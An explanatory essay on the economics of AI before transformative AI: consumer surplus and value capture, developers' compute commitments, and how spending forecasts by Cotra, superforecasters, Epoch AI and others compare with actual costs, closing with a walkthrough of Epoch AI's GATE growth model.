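# The economic value of AI before transformative AI, and how much investors will commit to reach it

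## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence is already a large business. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sell access to language models that write software, answer questions and do office work, and customers pay by subscription or by use. None of these products has yet changed the economy the way steam power and factories did. The companies spend heavily, partly to serve today's customers and partly to build stronger systems that might change it that much. How soon those systems can exist depends partly on how much today's products earn and how much investors will commit in the hope of higher earnings.

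Such a system is usually called *transformative AI*. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) follows the writer Holden Karnofsky in defining it as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, but much faster. A jump to several times the normal rate of economic growth would count. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do, though definitions vary. An AGI that cost more to run than the people it replaced might barely change economic growth, and so might not be transformative. *Intermediate AI* means products that are useful enough to sell but not transformative. A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable models.

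In *training*, computers adjust a model over many examples, and the cost grows with the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. (*Inference* is the computation that runs the finished model for customers.) If transformative AI takes a great deal of training, when it arrives depends partly on who will pay for it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a well-known 2020 forecast on this idea. The research group Epoch AI breaks the forecast into two parts: how much computation is needed, and when somebody can afford it. The second part depends on *willingness to spend*, the most that a developer or its backers would pay for one training run or one program, which in turn depends on what earlier products earned. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, points out that AI too weak to automate science could still earn a lot of money, which could pay for bigger models and make the decisive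 training run affordable earlier than Cotra projected.

All of this assumes that computing is the bottleneck, and it may not be. Karnofsky grants that developers also need researchers, experiments and some way to give a system enough practice at the hardest tasks. Someone might also find a far cheaper method. In either case, we could infer less from the size of the budget about when transformative AI will arrive.

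### Value, revenue and capital

Suppose a bookkeeping tool saves a firm $100 a year and sells for $20 a year. With a million customers, it creates $100 million of value a year, of which the seller collects $20 million as revenue and the customers keep $80 million. *Value capture* is the share of the benefit that the seller keeps. Here it is 20 percent measured by revenue, and less measured by profit, because the tool costs money to run. If the seller expects ten times as many customers and signs a contract for $300 million of computing over the next five years, it is committing capital in advance, based on customers it doesn't have yet.

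Then a rival offers the same tool for $5, and the seller has to match that price. Each customer still saves $100, so the value hasn't changed. But revenue drops to $5 million, and the seller still owes the $300 million.

For real AI products, the gap between value and revenue is wider than in the example. Economists call the customers' part *consumer surplus*, the most that people would pay for something minus what they do pay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimate that generative AI produced about $97 billion of consumer surplus in the United States in 2024, when sellers' revenue there was roughly $7 billion. Collis multiplied 82.3 million users by $98 a month, the average payment they would accept to give up the tools. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean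 of $98 but a median of $3.40 in its July 2025 survey, so a minority of users who value the tools highly accounts for most of the total.

Low value capture also occurs outside AI. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the postwar United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations. He counted the extra profits from innovating, not revenue, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Collis's. In both estimates, buyers get the vast majority of the benefit, so a technology can be worth a great deal to society and still be a poor investment.

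One form of capital is *capital expenditure*, which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Most of it comes from *hyperscalers*, companies that own very large data centers, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The other form is the *purchase commitment*, a contract to buy computing capacity in later years, which is money promised but not yet spent. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing shows that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The commitment covers several years, so comparing it with half a year's revenue would exaggerate the strain. A fairer comparison is with the roughly $10.8 billion in signed customer contracts that Anthropic had yet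 to deliver.

How firm a commitment is depends on the contract. Anthropic owes much of the $475 billion even if its customers use very little, but not all commitments are this binding. In May 2026 the company agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion over the full term. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), so less than $4 billion is firm at any moment.

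*Run-rate revenue* is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so it measures the current pace of sales rather than the money booked over a year. Anthropic reported a run rate above $65 billion in July 2026, while Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives second-quarter revenue of a little over $11.5 billion, or about $46 billion over four such quarters. The two figures are compatible because sales were rising so fast that revenue in the latest weeks was far above the quarter's average.

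### How earnings turn into computing power

When a developer sells a model, the sales bring in cash and give investors evidence about what the next model could earn. Investors then buy shares, lend, or build data centers to rent out, and they can supply much more money than the sales did. The developer spends the money on computing power. It uses some of that power for research and training, which may produce a better model, and some for inference, so that more customers can use the model. A better model with more capacity sells more, so the next round starts from a higher level of sales.

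Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, calls this a flywheel. Friar, who is OpenAI's chief financial officer, notes that the company's computing capacity and revenue grew at similar rates. Capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion to over $20 billion. She concludes that more computing would have brought in more revenue sooner. She may be right, but the same pattern would appear if revenue came first and paid for the computing, and there are only three data points for each. Her explanation fits 2026 better, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and in a shortage extra capacity does turn into sales.

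Investors decide whether to fund the next round by comparing money later with money now. The *required return* is the yearly return they demand before they will fund a project of a given risk. *Net present value* is the project's future profits, discounted to today at that rate, minus its cost. Suppose a data center costs $100 now and pays back $150 in three years, with nothing in between:

- At a required return of 10 percent: $150 ÷ 1.10³ = $112.70, so the net present value is +$12.70.
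- At a required return of 20 percent: $150 ÷ 1.20³ = $86.81, so the net present value is −$13.19.

Only the first investor builds. At a required return of about 14.5 percent, the project's net present value is zero, which means it earns exactly that return.

The calculation also works in reverse. If an investor who requires a return of 20 percent a year spends the $100, they presumably expect at least $172.80 in year three. Economists call this kind of inference, from what people pay for to what they believe, *revealed preference*. It gives only an average over possible outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of $1,728 and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing would justify the same $100, so investors may spend heavily because they are confident of a good business or because they see a small chance of an enormous one.

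### Where the loop can break

Falling prices are the most visible threat to AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent (*Building abundant intelligence*, 2026). Usage has to grow fivefold to make up for a cut that large. Across the industry, usage has so far more than kept up. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending has risen even as computing costs have fallen, because people find more uses for a cheaper product. Lower prices also do little harm if the seller's own costs fall as fast. The danger is that competition will push prices down faster than costs, and Anthropic's prospectus lists forced price cuts as a risk.

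Capability could also stall. Customers pay a premium for the best model only while it is ahead of the others. The Epoch Brief put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. A developer whose next model disappointed would therefore have only months before buyers could get something similar for little more than the cost of running it.

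AI developers can lose financing for reasons unrelated to AI. *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that investors tolerate losses for now but would stop in a recession or bear market. This risk is worse because developers have to plan data centers years ahead, while their customers can often leave at short notice. Friar says OpenAI responds by committing capital in stages as demand appears, which limits the damage but also limits how fast the company can grow.

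The last weak point is the physical supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they will hold 80 percent within five years. From then on they can grow only as fast as total supply. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. By then the loop would need something close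 to transformative AI to keep paying for itself. A slowdown would not stop progress, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

### One training run, one developer, one industry

"Spending on AI" can mean three different amounts. The smallest is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs made up about 23 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, the two Chinese developers they examined. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but in all three cases the widely quoted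 cost of training the model was a small part of what the company spent on computing for R&D.

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. These sums are each developer's whole budget, which covers inference as well as research.

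The largest amount is industry capital expenditure, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Much of that spending has little to do with frontier models. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller models and other companies' projects. Adding a developer's budget to the industry's capital expenditure would also count some spending twice. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers own 71 percent of AI computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Their rent pays for machines that are already included in other companies' capital expenditure.

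Mixing up the levels of spending can throw a forecast off by a factor of hundreds. Karnofsky's summary of Cotra has developers eventually able to spend $1 trillion or more on training large models. That figure covers only training, so the industry's current spending of close to $1 trillion a year does not show that the threshold has been reached. Anthropic's research computing cost $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If final training runs took the same share there as in Denain and Wu's three companies, they cost roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in total. The levels also don't have to move together. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5 while data center construction continued.

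### The kinds of evidence

Each of the three quantities has its own sources of evidence. Economists' experiments and surveys can show what AI is worth to its current users. Company accounts show how much of that value sellers keep and what it costs them to keep it. Investment records show how much capital has gone in and how much revenue it would take to repay it. Earlier booms and state projects show how much of its income a society has been willing to put into one technology, and how investors fared.

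Expectations are harder to observe. Researchers infer them from spending, by estimating the future profits that would justify current investment, and from asset prices, by working out what share prices and interest rates would look like if investors thought transformative AI was close. They use growth models to estimate how much investors should spend, and how early, given assumptions about how much AI could add to output. Timeline forecasters assume a path of spending and estimate when the necessary computing will become affordable.

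## Timeline forecasts that assume how much will be spent

For her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, had to assume how much developers would spend on their largest training run in each year up to 2100. Later forecasters made different assumptions, some about spending on a single run and some about spending across the whole industry. The assumptions for the early years can now be compared with actual spending.

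### From dollars to computation

Forecasters count computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. In Cotra's model, the computation a developer can afford in a given year is the money it will spend on one training run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer FLOP.

For 2025 Cotra assumed $1 billion and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which multiply to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From then on, spending doubles every two years at first, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years. If the figure for algorithms is two and a half, the decade to 2035 works out as follows:

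- Spending: five doublings, or 32 times as many dollars.
- Computing prices: four halvings, or 16 times as much computation per dollar.
- Algorithms: four halvings, worth another factor of 16.

Together these give a factor of 8,192, so a developer in 2035 could afford the equivalent of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Whether that is enough depends on the other half of the model, where Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computation training would take. If a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child, 10²⁸ FLOP might be enough. If developers had to match all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons evolved, they would need about 10⁴¹. Cotra put most weight on guesses in between, centered from 10³² to 10³⁷, according to Epoch AI's summary of the report. The probability that training is affordable by a given year is the weighted share of these guesses that falls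 below the amount of computation developers could afford that year. Her median year was around 2050.

With a range that wide, even large changes in assumed spending change the forecast less than one might expect. Cotra tried a few in an interview with the podcast host Filan. Starting spending at $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the chance of transformative AI within five years from 3 percent to 10 percent. Doubling spending every year raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 20 percent to 25 percent.

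### Where Cotra's spending path came from

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasons. Cotra extrapolated to $1 billion for 2025 from her guess that the most expensive unpublished run so far had cost $2 million to $8 million. Reaching $1 billion would take a doubling about every six months, which matched the recent pace and which a company like Google could afford. She thought excitement about deep learning would be enough to get runs of a few hundred million dollars funded, given "promising research results and/or very modest value-added". Her path up to 2025 therefore doesn't depend on AI products earning much.

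For the years after that, Cotra looked at how much large technology companies could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and market values in the industry were close to $1 trillion. A company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a promising enough project, and if AI kept improving, these companies would also grow as a share of the economy. She concluded that by 2040 one of them could put hundreds of billions of dollars into a transformative model. She expected such a project to cost two to ten times as much as the computing for its final training run, and settled on $100 billion for that run. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years, spending would have to double 6.6 times, or once every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years in the report and used two and a half in the interview with Filan.

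The last input is a ceiling on spending. Using the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents, Cotra assumed that the computing for one run would never cost more than 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Once spending reaches that ceiling, it grows only as fast as that economy, at 3 percent a year.

The precedents aren't quite comparable, because the Manhattan and Apollo budgets paid for entire programs and the ceiling covers only the computing for one run. By Cotra's ratio, a project whose final run cost 1 percent of a year's GDP would cost 2 to 10 percent in total. Cotra told Filan that some readers objected to the ceiling as "eye-popping" and others as far below what it would be rational to spend on transformative AI.

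When Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux". In 2022, after technology shares fell, she said that a $1 billion training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

### What the superforecasters expected

That same year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar used the median superforecaster answers to derive inputs for Cotra's model, with spending starting at $35 million and doubling every 8.4 years. At that pace, the most expensive run in 2050 would cost about $300 million.

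Many of the forecasters multiplied the current training cost by a modest factor. They pointed out that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that developers were running short of text to train on. Some expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to make bigger budgets unnecessary. Those who forecast higher spending looked at company budgets and past megaprojects, and a few argued that developers would spend more on training as AI created more value.

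The two sets of inputs produce very different forecasts. American GDP was $23.3 trillion in 2021. With 3 percent annual growth it reaches about $26.2 trillion in 2025, so a ceiling of 1 percent of GDP starts at $262 billion and rises 3 percent a year. In Cotra's forecast, spending on one training run starts at $1 billion and grows 41 percent a year. The ceiling is 262 times higher at the start, and that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.41 ÷ 1.03, or 1.37, each year. Spending therefore reaches the ceiling after between 17 and 18 years, in 2042, when one training run costs about $440 billion.

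The superforecasters' spending grows 8.6 percent a year, so it gains only about 5 percent a year on a ceiling that starts 7,500 times higher. In 2100 the costliest run costs $17 billion, and the ceiling stands at $2.4 trillion. Changing one input at a time separates the effect of the low start from that of the slow growth:

| Costliest run in 2025 | Doubling time | Year spending reaches 1% of GDP |
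|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Cotra) | 2 years (Cotra) | 2042 |
| $35 million (superforecasters) | 2 years (Cotra) | 2053 |
| $1 billion (Cotra) | 8.4 years (superforecasters) | 2130 |
| $35 million (superforecasters) | 8.4 years (superforecasters) | 2193 |

The low start delays spending from reaching the ceiling by about a decade, and the slow growth delays it by almost nine years. Cotra's actual model would give somewhat later dates, because its growth slows as spending nears the ceiling. She told Filan that the model reaches the ceiling around 2035 with an initial doubling time of one year, around 2050 with two and a half years, and not until 2070 with three years. None of these is a date for transformative AI, which could become affordable long before spending reaches the ceiling, or never.

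Hadshar also ran the full model with the superforecasters' inputs for spending, computing prices and algorithms. The chance that training would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to about 20 percent, and the median date moved to around 2090. The doubling time of spending accounted for more of the change than any other input.

The superforecasters would not have accepted 2090. When the organizers asked them directly, they gave a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output grows by more than 15 percent, by 2070. Cotra's model gives about 35 percent with their inputs, so they evidently doubted much more in the model than its spending path.

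### Extending the trend in training costs

A forecaster can also extrapolate from what companies have already spent, without estimating what they could afford. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) did this with 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. It estimated each system's cost by dividing the computation used in training by the computation that a dollar of hardware could deliver at the time. Costs grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year across all the systems, but only about 1.6 a year among the largest ones since late 2015.

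The analysis then used Cotra's ceiling to estimate when a single training run would cost $233 billion, or 1 percent of American GDP in 2021. The most expensive system in the data was Google's Minerva, at an estimated $3.27 million in mid-2022, so costs would have to rise about 71,000-fold. They would reach the ceiling in 2032 at the faster growth rate and in 2047 at the slower one, a difference due entirely to which systems are counted.

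Epoch AI's best guess was 2040, with a 90 percent range of 2033 to 2062. It started from $380 million in 2025 and used the slower growth rate. Relying partly on intuition, the author had raised the starting figure to correct for likely underestimates and lowered the growth rate to allow for an expected slowdown. A later Epoch AI analysis, which covered only frontier models and included the cost of energy, found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

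### Forecasts in which earnings matter

In Cotra's model, investors don't react to what AI earns before it becomes transformative. Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, changed this in a successor model in 2023. In his model, AI begins to automate work, including some of the research that improves AI, well before it can do all of it. Once investors notice how valuable this is, they increase spending faster, which brings full automation closer. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives his median date as 2043, compared with 2053 in the original model. Davidson still had to choose when investors would notice AI's value and how strongly they would respond.

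Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI investment across the industry would pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. He expected a single training cluster (a set of computers wired together to work on one job) to cost $1 trillion or more by about 2030. Revenue was central to his argument, and he thought one large technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by around mid-2026.

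In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that the industry would be spending trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, but his own company was spending more cautiously. On a podcast that February he said Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players". *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* argues that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would probably be worse off as a result.

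### How the forecasts have held up

These forecasts measure different things, and it is especially easy to confuse the price of a cluster with the cost of a training run. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of hardware that lasts two years and uses all of it for three months to train one model. The run uses an eighth of the hardware's life, so it costs $1.25 billion. A similar run on Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would cost around $125 billion, which is close to what Cotra expected, but ten years sooner.

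| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Nearest comparable figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Costliest run, 2025 | $1 billion | About $490 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Costliest run, end of 2024 | $35 million | At least $50 million, probably several hundred million |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Costliest run, start of 2025 | $380 million | About $490 million, half a year later |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI investment, 2027 | Over $1 trillion | Over $1 trillion projected for hyperscalers |
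| Amodei, 2026 | Industry spending, 2028 or 2029 | Trillions | $1.9 trillion and $3.1 trillion if hyperscalers stay on trend |

*Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* reports Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run by computation. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost in Epoch AI's database, and that record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026.

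Cotra's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about two, or somewhat more after inflation, since it was in 2020 dollars. But it also covered unreleased models, which she thought could cost several times as much as published ones, so the true record cost may be closer to her figure than the publicly known one.

The superforecasters missed by much more. xAI spent more on Grok 4 in 2025 than the median superforecaster expected anyone to spend on a single training run by 2050. Grok 4 cost over nine times as much as Meta's 2024 model Llama 3, which puts Llama 3 at roughly $50 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on final training runs for models such as GPT-4.5.

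Cotra's forecast of computation was close. She had expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Two errors nearly canceled out, because xAI spent half as much as she had assumed, but each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computation.

Astral Codex Ten discusses a 2025 evaluation by John Crox, who compared the yearly growth rates in these models with newer data. It finds that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on willingness to spend. The largest known error in their forecasts was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the 30 percent they had assumed. With the newer data, Davidson's model puts AGI in 2030.

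That grade looks generous on spending, though. A two-year doubling time means growth of 1.4-fold a year, while the cost of frontier training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Over five years, spending would grow about 6-fold at the first rate and 80-fold at the second. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, a single run would reach 1 percent of American GDP around 2033, about nine years earlier than under Cotra's inputs. She expected growth to slow after 2025, but there is too little public data to tell whether it has.

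Forecasts of total spending look accurate so far. Epoch AI projects that hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on capital in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, which is what Aschenbrenner predicted three years ahead. The comparison is rough because some of that money isn't for AI and other companies build data centers too. His revenue forecast was too high, but not by much, since Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion in July 2026. The trillion-dollar cluster is much further off. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, so $1 trillion would buy about 26 of them.

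Amodei's forecast mostly requires the current trend to continue. Hyperscaler capital expenditure quadrupled in the three years after OpenAI released GPT-4, or about 1.6-fold growth a year. At that rate, it would reach $1.9 trillion in 2028 and $3.1 trillion in 2029. But in June 2026 Epoch AI expected capital spending at five hyperscalers to exceed the cash from their operations within months, so sustaining that growth would depend increasingly on outside investors.

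Davidson's idea that spending speeds up once people see what AI is worth partly fits the record. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure grew about 90-fold, though from a small base, from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly pace of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But over roughly the same period, the cost of the most expensive training run rose only about tenfold, according to Poleg. That is a doubling every year, no faster than before GPT-4. Investors responded to AI's value, but most of the new money seems to have gone into experiments, smaller runs and serving customers. A forecaster who correctly predicted the industry's total spending in 2023, but assumed that spending on the largest run would grow in proportion, would have greatly overestimated that run's cost.

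### Nobody in the model decides to invest

A spending forecast like Cotra's would not explain why the money arrives, even if it were perfectly accurate. Her model doesn't include customers or lenders, so its spending path would stay the same if AI products stopped selling. She told Filan that she had assumed people would believe they had a good chance of building an extraordinarily powerful system. Her forecast estimates what developers would spend if they held that belief, but it doesn't cover what would lead them to hold it.

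This limits what we can conclude from a successful forecast. Cotra's figure for 2025 was roughly right, but frontier developers had billions of dollars in revenue by then, and her spending path had required almost no revenue. Her model does not distinguish investors who expect transformative AI from those who expect a good software business. Treating rising budgets as evidence for her dates would also be circular, since she assumed that budgets would rise.

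Cotra knew about this gap and told Filan how she would fill it. She would model the firm's incentives directly: how much of the profit from a transformative model it would keep, where it could borrow, and how much lenders would approve while they were still unsure the model would work. The revenue that AI companies were already returning to investors would help determine how much money was available.

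In reply to a reader of the draft, she sketched the calculation. It starts with the extra output that a transformative model would produce worldwide, then takes the share that its developer could keep. The size of the leading firm could depend on its profits from smaller models. From these, one can work out the most that a rational firm would invest. She did not do the calculation, but guessed that companies would probably spend less than the rational amount, because the profits could be larger than any in history while the capital a company can raise is limited.

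## Growth models that calculate how much investment would pay

In March 2025 Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that does a calculation like the one Cotra sketched, but without the firm. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a world economy in which a single decision-maker, called a *social planner*, chooses how much to spend on AI each year. The planner has no shareholders or rivals and cares only about how much people can consume, now and later. The model estimates how much investment in AI would be worth making if all its benefits counted, whoever received them.

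In the model, investment and research increase computing power, which lets AI do more kinds of work and so raises output. The planner reinvests part of the extra output in AI.

### From money to computing power

GATE measures computing power as *effective compute*, the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. The planner can buy more chips, pay for research into better chips, or pay for research into better algorithms. Better algorithms improve the output of every existing chip at once, while advances in chip design take effect only as people install new chips. Failure and obsolescence remove about 30 percent of the stock of chips each year.

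Research has diminishing returns. For chips and algorithms alike, the model uses this equation:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (research spending)^λ ÷ (current efficiency)^φ

Here θ is a constant that Epoch AI fits to recent progress. For algorithms, the defaults are λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32. Doubling research spending therefore speeds up progress by about a tenth (2^0.14 ≈ 1.10). Each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about a fifth, because the easier ideas have already been found. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling.

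Buying a lot of chips quickly is expensive too, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build. Economists call the extra expense of expanding fast an *adjustment cost*. Let x be the computing added in a year, as a multiple of what already exists. With the default settings, adding it costs

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] ÷ 8

times the list price of the existing stock. If the planner adds as much computing as the world already has, x is 1 and the bill is 10 times the list price. If the planner adds twice as much as the world has, the bill is 78 times the price of the existing stock, or 39 times the list price of the new chips. A planner in a hurry therefore spends most of the hardware budget on haste, and a huge investment in GATE buys far fewer chips than the same money would at today's prices.

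### From computing power to output

The planner divides computing power between training and inference. Training determines which tasks AI can do. GATE ranks all the work in the economy from the easiest task to the hardest and assumes that machines can already do 10 percent of it. The share stays at 10 percent until training compute reaches a threshold. Each tenfold increase beyond that adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do all the work at 10^36.5 FLOP.

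With the default settings, the threshold is about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each tenfold increase beyond it adds about 15 percentage points. But developers in the model can make up for a training run about 300 times smaller by having the system compute for longer on each problem, so a run of roughly 10^28 FLOP is enough to cross the threshold. That is only about twenty times the size of Grok 4's, and better algorithms would shrink the gap further, which helps explain why growth takes off so soon in the model.

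The figure of 10^36.5 comes from Cotra's 2020 report, so GATE can't independently support her timeline. It is also subject to the same uncertainty about how much training compute full automation would require.

Inference determines how much of each task AI does. The model counts "digital workers" by dividing the computing power assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one person at it. That amount rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The model starts in 2025 with 10^28 FLOP a year, enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task or ten thousand on the hardest.

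The last part of the model turns labor into output:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is a constant, and T combines the labor of people and AI across all tasks. T isn't a simple sum, because having plenty of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Tᵢ is the labor that goes into task i. Because ρ is negative, output depends most on the scarcest tasks. Even if AI did unlimited amounts of the tasks it can do, the remaining tasks would limit output, which economists call a *Baumol effect*. This limit is tighter the further ρ is below zero.

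### The $25 trillion result

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, under the GATE model's default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, or about 24 percent of world output. Even in 2026, the industry's actual capital expenditure was close to $1 trillion, less than 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI's post launching the model, *GATE* (2025), had put the planner's initial investment at 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and called the figure unrealistic.

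The growth figures are just as large. In the model, output may grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and the default run has 23 percent growth in 2027. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2 percent over ten years. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. They rely on the model for broad patterns, and were surprised by how little automation it took to speed up growth.

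We can check roughly where growth on this scale comes from. Suppose the share of automated tasks rises from 10 to 30 percent, AI labor is unlimited at those tasks, and the stock of ordinary capital stays the same. The production equation then gives these increases in output:

| Strength of bottlenecks | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Default (ρ = −0.65) | 51% | 29% |
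| Tightest the model allows (ρ = −5) | 22% | 3% |

If the 51 percent gain takes two years, output grows by about 23 percent a year. The default run also assumes that people switch jobs instantly. In this calculation, the gain remains large with either tight bottlenecks or immobile workers, but nearly disappears with both.

The planner spends so much because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho point out that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated labor could capture much of that. If spending now brought full automation forward by one year, the world would gain an extra $50 trillion two decades from now, which is worth $18.8 trillion today at the model's default discount rate of 5 percent. An investment of $25 trillion would then pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by about sixteen months.

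The planner also values an extra dollar less when people are richer. If consumption had doubled by then, each extra dollar would be worth only 37 percent as much under the default settings. The investment would have to bring full automation forward by three to four years to pay for itself, so it is much less clearly worthwhile.

### How the results change with the assumptions

According to Epoch AI's documentation, the model's most important settings are the computation needed for full automation, the range of training over which automation happens, and the returns to research on chips and on algorithms. Nobody has good evidence for any of these. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried different settings in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. When Fradkin reduced the range over which automation happens from 55 to 40 percent of the distance to full automation,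 the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values he could and still got 10 percent growth in 2030. He objected that a planning tool should allow for scenarios with no takeoff.

Epoch AI's model has three optional additions that make its predictions more conservative. One reduces the returns to research, because the people who pay for research don't receive all its benefits. Another makes the planner unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. The third prevents workers from changing tasks. Potlogea and Ho report that with all three switched on, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks. That is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

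The planner's investment is almost as robust to less favorable assumptions. Reducing the returns to research barely changes spending in 2025. Adding doubt about automation lowers it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, or more than $16 trillion.

These tests are less demanding than they sound. The research adjustment doesn't apply to chips and data centers, so the planner still counts their full benefit. In the uncertainty test, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can do everything. But 30 percent is enough for growth above 20 percent a year in the default run, so even the bad outcome is an economic boom. The test leaves out the possibility that the next model will be only slightly better than the last, which a real investor might worry about.

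The timing of investment also depends on how AI is assumed to raise output. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calculates the best rate of AI investment in a different model, DICE-AI. If AI only speeds up innovation, the best rate starts high and falls as new ideas become harder to find. If AI only automates tasks, the best rate generally rises, because the full effect of automation takes decades to appear. With both effects, it falls at first and rises later. In contrast, GATE's planner invests enormous sums at the start, even though GATE includes automation but no general speedup of innovation.

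### Objections to the model and Epoch AI's replies

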